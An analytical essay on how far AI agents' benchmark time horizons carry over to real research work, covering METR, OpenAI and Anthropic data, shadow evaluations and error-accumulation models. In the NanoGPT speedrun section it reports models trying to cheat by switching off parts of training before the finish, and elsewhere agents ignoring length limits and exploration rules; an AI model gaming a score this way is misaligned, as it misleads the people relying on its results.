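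METR added more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The article also reports that METR describes the level of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

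These two results are compatible if a borderline design is one that a researcher might consider but wouldn't use. In that case, models improved over the year without yet producing an evaluation that METR wanted. How far they are from human-level performance depends on how often a METR researcher's first design would meet the same standard.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment can establish how good a philosophical argument is, so the standard has to come from people, who disagree with one another. If the scores of any two experts had a correlation of 0.5, even a grader who always gave the average score of all experts would have a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with any one of them. Comparing a model with human graders is therefore more informative than looking at its correlation with experts alone.

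Training probably explains part of the weakness, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction. A developer would need many examples of good and bad choices, and would often have to wait months to learn which were good.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents independently complete tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

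The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% |
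| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain this ranking. Agents have the lowest success rate on code for running models, even though an engineer can test whether new code gives the same output as the old code and runs faster. They do well at answering technical questions, although no program can check most of the answers. Length may explain some of this, since answering a question usually takes less time than changing a large software system. The low success rate for building environments does agree with METR's finding that models are poor at designing evaluations.

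OpenAI estimates both how long a task would take a human and whether the agent succeeded. Real work rarely allows the automatic scoring and timed human attempts that METR relied on. A researcher who gives a job to an agent is unlikely to repeat it by hand just to time it, and may discover a mistake only weeks after accepting the result.

The success rate also depends on whether successes with human help count. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, so counting those as failures would cut the success rate by more than half. But the agent might have succeeded without help in some of these cases, since the researcher may have changed the goal or noticed a quicker way to reach it. METR's tests avoid this problem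 because the agent gets its full instructions at the start and nobody steps in.

The improvement since March is harder to interpret than the October figures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of it may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose that in both months agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of jobs writing code for running models. If monitoring grows from 10% of the delegated work in March to 40% in October, and coding jobs make up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of job.

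Delegation can also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate. Testing each new model on a fixed set of tasks would separate these effects from real improvement, but the set would soon stop resembling researchers' actual work.

Whether a job is worth delegating to an agent depends on how long the result takes to check, as well as on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a three-hour job 46% of the time, and the researcher has to do the whole job whenever it fails, delegating saves an average of 83 minutes, not counting the time spent checking. If checking takes 15 minutes, the researcher still saves 68 minutes on average, but if it takes 90 minutes, the researcher loses seven.

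Researchers at OpenAI evidently find many jobs worth giving to agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey, the median answer was that a team would give up 30% of its computing power to keep its coding agents for three months. In a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40%. The choices were hypothetical and the respondents build the product, so their answers are better evidence that agents are useful than of how large the benefit is.

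### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that figures from inside companies contradict the benchmark horizons. In data Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. Naam estimates the equivalent for OpenAI at 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and errors in the agents' tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours.

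For newer models, Naam extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, an increase of about five points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam concludes that the extrapolated horizons, about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, are 33 and 41 times the real figures. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

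OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. In METR's curve, the natural logarithm of the odds of success is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

This calculation assumes that typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. October's success rates of 46% and 35% give −0.16 and −0.62 on the left-hand side. Because the lengths are one doubling apart, the slope β is the difference between these values, 0.46, and the 50% horizon h is about 2.2 hours. At 80% success the left-hand side is 1.39, about three times β, so the task must be three doublings shorter than h, or about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives the other column.

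| Estimate from OpenAI's success rates | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. Still, the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate, since the same data give minutes at 80% and over two hours at 50%.

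The 80% horizon also seems to have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. It hardly moved, while the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's suite. This would happen if agents became able to finish many more long tasks but still failed a good share of short ones. The calculation can't establish that, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Changing October's 35% by one percentage point either way moves the 80% horizon to 13 or 20 minutes. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

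Naam's comparison also mixes two kinds of human worker. METR's times come mostly from contractors, who took up to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, they would give a much shorter time for the same job than METR's suite would. Naam accepts that expertise could account for a factor of ten but replies that the gap is larger. However, a factor of ten would reduce the 33-fold gap to only about threefold, and a factor of 18 would reduce it to less than twofold.

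Part of what remains may come from the extrapolation, since no one has measured a nine-hour horizon at 80% success for the models OpenAI's researchers were using. The rest could easily come from the messiness of real work, where an agent may fail because nobody told it that a colleague was using the same files.

The choice of tasks could bias Naam's figures either way. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the success rates and the horizons based on them probably overstate how well agents would do on all work of a given length. For short tasks, the bias may run the other way. Explaining a ten-minute job to an agent can take nearly as long as doing it, so researchers may delegate mainly the difficult ones, which would lower the 80% horizon.

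Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean a company can leave agents alone with several hours of its work. The comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. A 33-fold gap also doesn't imply slow progress, because it is only about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag METR's trend by about 18 months. Naam's forecast of much slower progress therefore depends on the gap widening, and his evidence for that covers four months at one company. Google has published figures for only one period.

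### Two unpublished research questions

Agents can go wrong in more ways when the task is a whole research project. Peter Kirgis and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton, tested this with two AI papers that nobody outside the original projects had seen. They call the method a "shadow evaluation" in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

Two research teams each wrote down the main question of a paper they had spent months on. For each question, an agent then had six days to find an answer and write its own paper, with thousands of dollars to spend on model use and computing. It couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The teams reviewed the agent's papers and clearly rejected both.

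Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly gave them up after testing them on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither agent changed its basic approach after that. Giving up so quickly is a problem in research because a poor result can come from a bad idea or a bad test, and someone has to decide which was at fault.

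The agents could get feedback on their drafts from an AI reviewer, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of running a better experiment. Unlike a failing unit test, a critical review can't be resolved with one obvious fix, and adding a caveat can seem like an adequate response.

Other failures had little to do with research judgment. Both agents finished with hours left before the deadline and more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although they could see how much remained and had been told to use it. They also ignored limits on paper length and rules about how much time to spend exploring. Better scaffolds or further training might fix these faults without making a model better at choosing ideas.

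Two projects are too few to give a success rate, since an agent that succeeded at half of all such projects would fail two random ones a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The logs are better evidence than the rejections because they record specific decisions that a supervisor would have questioned. The logs come from models from before autumn 2026, and the newest ones might do better.

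### Ideas for the NanoGPT speedrun

METR studied the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person buy the same improvement. The study shows that a clear score doesn't remove the need for judgment. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. Because training is so short, anyone can test an idea in minutes.

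To estimate what the human work cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain cost roughly $2,500, a figure METR considers very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so guessing correctly which ideas will work saves a lot of money in this contest.

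The agents started from the March 2026 record, after volunteers had found most of the savings, and each could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. Agents could find a small improvement cheaply, but additional spending on them produced less improvement than the same spending on human work would have.

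GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but METR's checks showed that their gains were random variation. Random variation is easy to mistake for progress when improvements are small. If the measured time varies by 0.5% from run to run and an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, the best of them will look about 1.25% faster on average. An agent therefore needs to decide which promising results are worth retesting, and to repeat those tests before relying on them.

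The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project in some form, but many weren't very original. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and described most of the others as adjusting settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. Greenblatt's AI research agents also favoured small adjustments when progress was easy to measure.

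METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, any of which might have done better. It also compared people working alone with agents working alone. A researcher who chooses the ideas and lets an agent test them could be more productive than either, but measuring by how much would require an experiment in which the same researchers work with and without an agent.

### What "judgment" and "taste" refer to

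Researchers use "judgment" and "taste" for several abilities that may not improve together. OpenAI's staff mainly use "research taste" to mean knowing which ideas are worth testing before there are any results. METR's philosophy task measures the ability to assess finished work, and its evaluation-design task requires a model to produce something experts will want to use. The agents in the shadow evaluations could suggest good directions but were poor at deciding when to persist with one or give it up.

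None of these abilities has a measured time horizon yet. OpenAI's claims about automation also exclude much of this work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". The report defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set the research priorities.

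Interviews with OpenAI's staff suggest that agents now contribute some ideas. The pretraining researchers attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, Infobae reports that they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the central ideas to people.

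These are a few people's recollections, and it's hard to tell who came up with an idea in a long conversation. But they describe a change in the same direction as METR's grades for evaluation design. One pretraining researcher believed people were still better at recognising which ideas matter, but had no confidence that this would last. Colleagues complained that agents produced low-quality work that needed close review before anyone used it in a larger experiment.

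METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Each data point needs expert reviewers, who are slow and expensive and may apply a different standard a year later. A grade that rises from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement but can't be converted into a doubling time.

An AI company can speed up its research even while people make most of these choices. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but was very uncertain about that figure. Anthropic's staff told METR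 that research advanced mainly with AI's help and much less through fully autonomous AI work.

Employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If agents make experiments quicker to run but people still choose and interpret them, the human part soon takes up most of the time. A researcher who spends 40% of the week choosing and interpreting experiments could finish at most 2.5 times as much work, however fast the agents become.

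METR's estimate of the acceleration relies on an index that measures easily verified tasks, so it may overstate the real improvement. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its answer.

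## Can the three limits be told apart?

Models do best in software, where training data is plentiful, tests are cheap and AI companies spend heavily. Any of these could account for the success, and comparing software with nursing can't show which one does, because the two fields differ in all of them at once. A simple formula makes the difficulty clear:

success = aD + bF + cV

Here D is the amount of training data, F is how much of the task fits in the context window, and V is how easily a model can check its work. If D and V rise and fall together across fields, the results can be used to estimate the sum a + c but not a or c separately, so data could account for all of the combined effect or none of it.

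The three factors also affect one another. Tests that are easy to run help create training data, as when researchers turned thousands of public projects into exercises for agents. Tests also reduce how much an agent has to hold in its context window, since it can start from a failing test instead of rereading the whole program. Companies have good reason to spend money where training already works.

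### Cases that differ in one factor

The best evidence comes from similar cases that differ in one factor. Nobody has measured all three limits on a common scale, so the ratings below are rough.

| Case | Training data | Fits in the window? | Check during the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 agents | Plentiful | No | Strong: tests and an existing compiler | Builds Linux, but well below expert quality |
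| Changes to very large programs (LoLBench), Claude Opus 5 | Plentiful | No | Weak | 14% solved |
| Brainfuck exercises in a single answer, GPT-5.4 | Scarce | Yes | None | 2 of 80 solved |
| Brainfuck written directly by an agent, GPT-5.4 | Scarce | Yes | Strong: it can run its programs | 29 of 80 solved |
| ARC-AGI-3 with only written notes, GPT-6 Astra | Little | Only what the notes keep | Strong: the game responds | 62.7% |
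| ARC-AGI-3 with better memory, GPT-6 Astra | Little | Mostly | Strong: the game responds | 98.6% |
| Persuading strangers by text | Plentiful | Yes | Weak: replies, but no measure of opinion | 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters |
| Two unpublished AI research questions | Plentiful on the field, none on the answers | Unclear | Weak | Experts rejected both papers |
| Code for running models at OpenAI | Plentiful in general, little on OpenAI's own systems | Unclear | Strong | 25% success |

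ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a controlled experiment on memory, because the model and the games stayed the same and only the harness changed. Comparing the programming languages Racket and Gleam is a similar test of training data, because the exercises were the same and models did far worse in Gleam, which has much less public code. The two Brainfuck rows show the value of being able to run a program, although an agent also gets more attempts and more room to work than a model that must reply once.

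Each of the three limits therefore matters somewhere. How much each contributes is harder to establish and may have no single answer, because the gain from removing one limit can depend on whether another has already been removed. GPT-5.4 solved 27 more Brainfuck exercises when it could run its programs, and another 50, for a total of 79, when it could also generate the Brainfuck from a familiar language. But the best models solved all 80 exercises in Python in a single answer, so running the programs adds nothing if the familiar language comes first.

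The three limits don't explain two of the cases well. A model in a conversation can't measure how far the other person's opinion has moved, yet it beats champion debaters. Its advantage seems to come from producing many factual claims quickly, which none of the three limits covers. Agents also usually fail at code for running models, even though engineers can test that code and public examples exist.

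The most direct attempt to find the cause within software also almost entirely failed. A researcher had GPT-5.4 enter the environments of METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and grade each task on about 25 features, such as whether it resembled likely training material and whether an agent could easily check its exact score. The researcher then compared four models' success on each task with the success that task length alone would predict. None of the three features chosen in advance as most promising had a clear effect, and the estimate for one was opposite to the expected direction. In a wider set, the only feature that showed any effect was whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches, and that effect was barely detectable.

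This result doesn't refute the three limits, because nearly all of METR's tasks are software jobs with automatic scoring. Among tasks this similar, a limit could appear to matter little even if it matters across a wider range of work. A model also assigned the grades, and the uncertainty intervals were wide. The result does show that nobody can yet predict from a short list of a software task's features whether an agent will fail.

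### When a task only looks uncheckable

Checkability may also depend on the model. In an informal experiment, 12 models released over about three years each tried three times to reproduce a 2018 study of AI debate by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that study, a small neural network judges which handwritten digit an image contains after seeing only six of its pixels. Two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The experimenter listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

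The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the ability seems to appear suddenly because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

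The experimenter concludes that a pass-or-fail verdict can hide years of steady progress, and that the job would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning in 2023. Training needs some attempts to score higher than others, and the attempts then were so bad that a checker could hardly have told them apart. If this is right, research judgment may look uncheckable today partly because models' attempts at it are still poor.

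The first conclusion is sound, and it applies to METR's evaluation-design task. Newsroom America reports that staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A count of useful designs would stay at zero even if the designs were steadily getting better. The second conclusion is weaker. Better attempts make a checker more informative, but someone still has to write the checker. Someone who knew the right answer could have written the 14 requirements in 2023, but nobody can write such a list for a research question that is still open.

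### Errors that accumulate

Perhaps agents fail at long tasks simply because there are more chances to make a fatal mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of this idea, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The probability of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is then

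S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive atoms. An agent with a half-life of one working day finishes Monday's work half the time, and both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step ruined the whole.

The model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

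t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, which is close. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, which implies 93. The Decoder reports a measured value of 27.

No constant failure rate fits both of Opus 4.5's time horizons, which are 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the model would finish 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%. A half-life of 84 minutes would match the 80% horizon, but the model would then finish only 9% of 289-minute tasks instead of half. Noise could explain part of the mismatch, since METR's published interval for the 50% horizon runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. But at a constant failure rate, even a 50% horizon of 110 minutes implies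 an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the measured 27.

One reading of the mismatch is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the overall time scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls during a task when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Opus 4.5 continued to puzzle Ord because its fitted k was similar to other models'. A k of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27.

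The other reading is that every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are much harder per minute than others. Suppose Opus 4.5 has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its success rate on 27-minute tasks is then

0.3 × 0.39 + 0.7 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

and on 289-minute tasks it is 0.7 × 0.72, or about 0.50, because the hard tasks contribute almost nothing. This mixture reproduces both measured horizons without any change in the failure rate during a task. Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

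*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that horizon curves can't be used to tell these readings apart. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's fitted curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising failure rate could have produced the curve. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about an eleventh of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate rises during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the agent's chance of succeeding twice in two runs of a one-hour task equals its chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours. For the typical leading model on METR's newer suite, Zhao's estimates put that task's length at about 86 minutes, which suggests a rising rate.

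That result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise in failure rate. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Without that second assumption, the result may only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than human working time. But none of Zhao's main tests showed a clearly falling failure rate, so the popular claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on has little support.

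Tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result 83% of the time, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Something about the tasks must explain these patterns, and the three limits are possible explanations.

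Accumulating errors are therefore better understood as part of the checkability account than as a rival to it, because agents need checks to find and repair their mistakes. The C compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, and the agents could not have finished it if every mistake had been permanent. Agents have also become better at recovering from mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs, 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, but only 2 of o1's 32 did. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early.

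### Eyesight, messiness, investment and unwritten knowledge

Weak **visual perception** can make some kinds of work harder, but it can't be the general explanation for agents' failures. It would explain why computer use lagged so far behind software in 2025. The OSWorld paper attributes many failures to poor skill at locating things on the screen, and freelance projects in architecture or animation also depend on seeing. But agents also fail at many text-only tasks, including LoLBench's changes to large programs and the unpublished research questions. ARC-AGI-3's harness writes out each screen as text, so Astra's 36-point gain there did not come from better vision.

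In 2025, METR itself proposed **messiness** as a possible limit. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features that distinguish real work from tests, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones.

Messiness as an explanation combines the other causes, so it doesn't identify what to fix. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, agents struggled most where there was no clear feedback or where they had to look for information. The first problem is a lack of checks, and the second depends on what reaches the context window. Messiness is still a useful warning about benchmark scores, and Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies is a recent version of that warning.

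Everyday errands can be messy without being long. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. Few people would need training to remember the pickup, and a larger context window probably wouldn't help the agents. They seem to struggle to notice which of many details matters when nothing signals a mistake.

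The pattern could also reflect where companies focus their effort. Training a small open model on thousands of similar projects nearly doubled its score at rebuilding software from a description but barely improved its other software skills. METR has suggested that good specifications and training on similar tasks could both help explain why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own suite.

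Investment is surely part of the cause, but it depends partly on how easily results can be checked. Companies can turn money into training more easily where a program can score the attempts, which is part of why they spend heavily on software tasks. Judgment tasks offer a better test, because companies badly want agents that can choose good research directions. If those abilities still lag after years of serious spending, underinvestment won't explain the lag. Outsiders can't run this test yet because the companies don't publish what they spend on each kind of training.

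**Unwritten knowledge** is the most convincing of these four. Much of the information a workplace task requires exists only in someone's head. METR's contractors were far slower than its maintainers partly because they lacked such knowledge, and an agent starting on an unfamiliar project seems to be in a similar position.

Unwritten knowledge could count as a data limit or a context limit, since it was neither in training nor in the window. But a larger window wouldn't supply facts nobody has recorded. A company would have to write them down or let the agent ask. Unwritten knowledge also can't explain failures on tasks that come with everything the agent needs, as most tasks in METR's suite do.

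### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's curves imply that success falls steeply as tasks get longer, but ratings by workers in many occupations imply a much gentler decline. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes these patterns as two ways automation could spread. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then do the same for slightly longer ones. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of all lengths, so workers have more warning.

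One study took 6,648 tasks from the US government's list of what each occupation involves, keeping only those where a language model seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. The researchers wrote up to two concrete examples of each task and had models answer them. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings across 41 models, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits. Models reached that level 60% of the time and did better than an average worker 27% of the time.

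The table compares the two slopes and shows what each would mean for a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length.

| Source | Change in log-odds when tasks are ten times as long | Success on the longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | −1.08 | 34% |
| Workers' ratings (Mertens and colleagues) | −0.27 | 53% |

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Removing METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only to −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Fitting each model separately still gave slopes much less steep than METR's. The team thinks the most likely reason is that METR uses fairly deterministic software problems, while their own tasks are more varied and have many acceptable answers.

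The form of the work probably matters more than the subject matter. Subject matter can't be the whole reason, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in their data was −0.29, almost the same as the average. Their models gave one written answer of at most 700 words, and the prompt contained all the necessary information. The computer and mathematical tasks took people about 20 hours on average, and a 700-word answer can hardly contain 20 hours of programming. A METR agent, by contrast, must take many actions that depend on one another, and the finished program has to run.

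The researchers reply that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely constrained them. But a model that stops at 500 words may have written only a plan for work that the worker would have finished. Raters who judge how a manager would react to a text may also miss faults that would appear when someone used it. The rising tide is therefore good evidence about advice, drafts and analysis, but weaker evidence about jobs that take people several days.

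Time horizons can mislead when success falls more steeply with task length in one dataset than in another. In the workers' ratings, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. Yet a year at the workers' rate would raise success from 60% to only about 68%, while the same doubling time with METR's slope would raise it to about 86%. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the success rate, which rose on 1.5-hour tasks from about 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in late 2025.

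Both accounts can be right about the tasks they cover. The ratings cover work where everything fits in the context window and an early error can affect little of what follows. For that work, task length hardly matters. Performance falls steeply with length when an agent must carry out a long series of dependent steps. This fits the finding that padding an agent's context did not measurably hurt performance, while adding steps did.

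### Experiments that would separate the causes

The cleanest test would vary all three factors within the same set of tasks. Researchers could write each programming task in a familiar language and in a newly invented one, supply a small project alone or inside millions of tokens of connected code, and let the agent run the tests or hide them. Comparing the eight resulting versions of each task would show the effect of each factor and whether one can substitute for another, as checks partly made up for unfamiliarity in Brainfuck.

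Detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 400 attempts in each group, or 800 in total, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. Detecting an interaction of the same size between two factors takes about four times as many. The attempts would also have to cover hundreds of different tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to give the same result. This is affordable for one-hour jobs but very expensive for projects that take an agent days.

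Zhao suggests studying accumulating errors by observing the same task at several lengths. An agent might build the first two features of a program, then the first four, then all eight, with repeated runs at each length. Researchers could also insert a known mistake halfway through some runs and measure how often the agent finds it. If agents recover only when tests are available, errors accumulate because of a lack of checks.

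Judgment tasks need expert grades that take less time to obtain. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes saving a copy of a software project and a rough specification before an engineer starts a job. Afterward, a model turns the specification into precise requirements and grading instructions, which the engineer can check quickly while they still remember the work. Testing agents on both the rough and the precise version of the job would show how much of their difficulty comes from unclear goals, although the precise version might also reveal part of the solution.

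A similar comparison could isolate unwritten knowledge. LoLBench's added description more than doubled Opus 5's success rate, but it combined a list of files with an account of what the new functions should do. Researchers could give some agents only the list and others only the account, and let a third group question a maintainer for half an hour. To isolate vision, they could have agents do the same office job once through the screen and once through typed commands.

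Investment is the hardest cause to isolate from outside the large companies, but researchers could partly test its effect with an open model. They could train the model on two kinds of work that it initially does equally badly, one that can be checked automatically and one that only experts can grade, using the same amount of computing and expert time for each. If experts found that the model improved equally on new tasks of both kinds, past investment would explain more of the present gap than checkability does.
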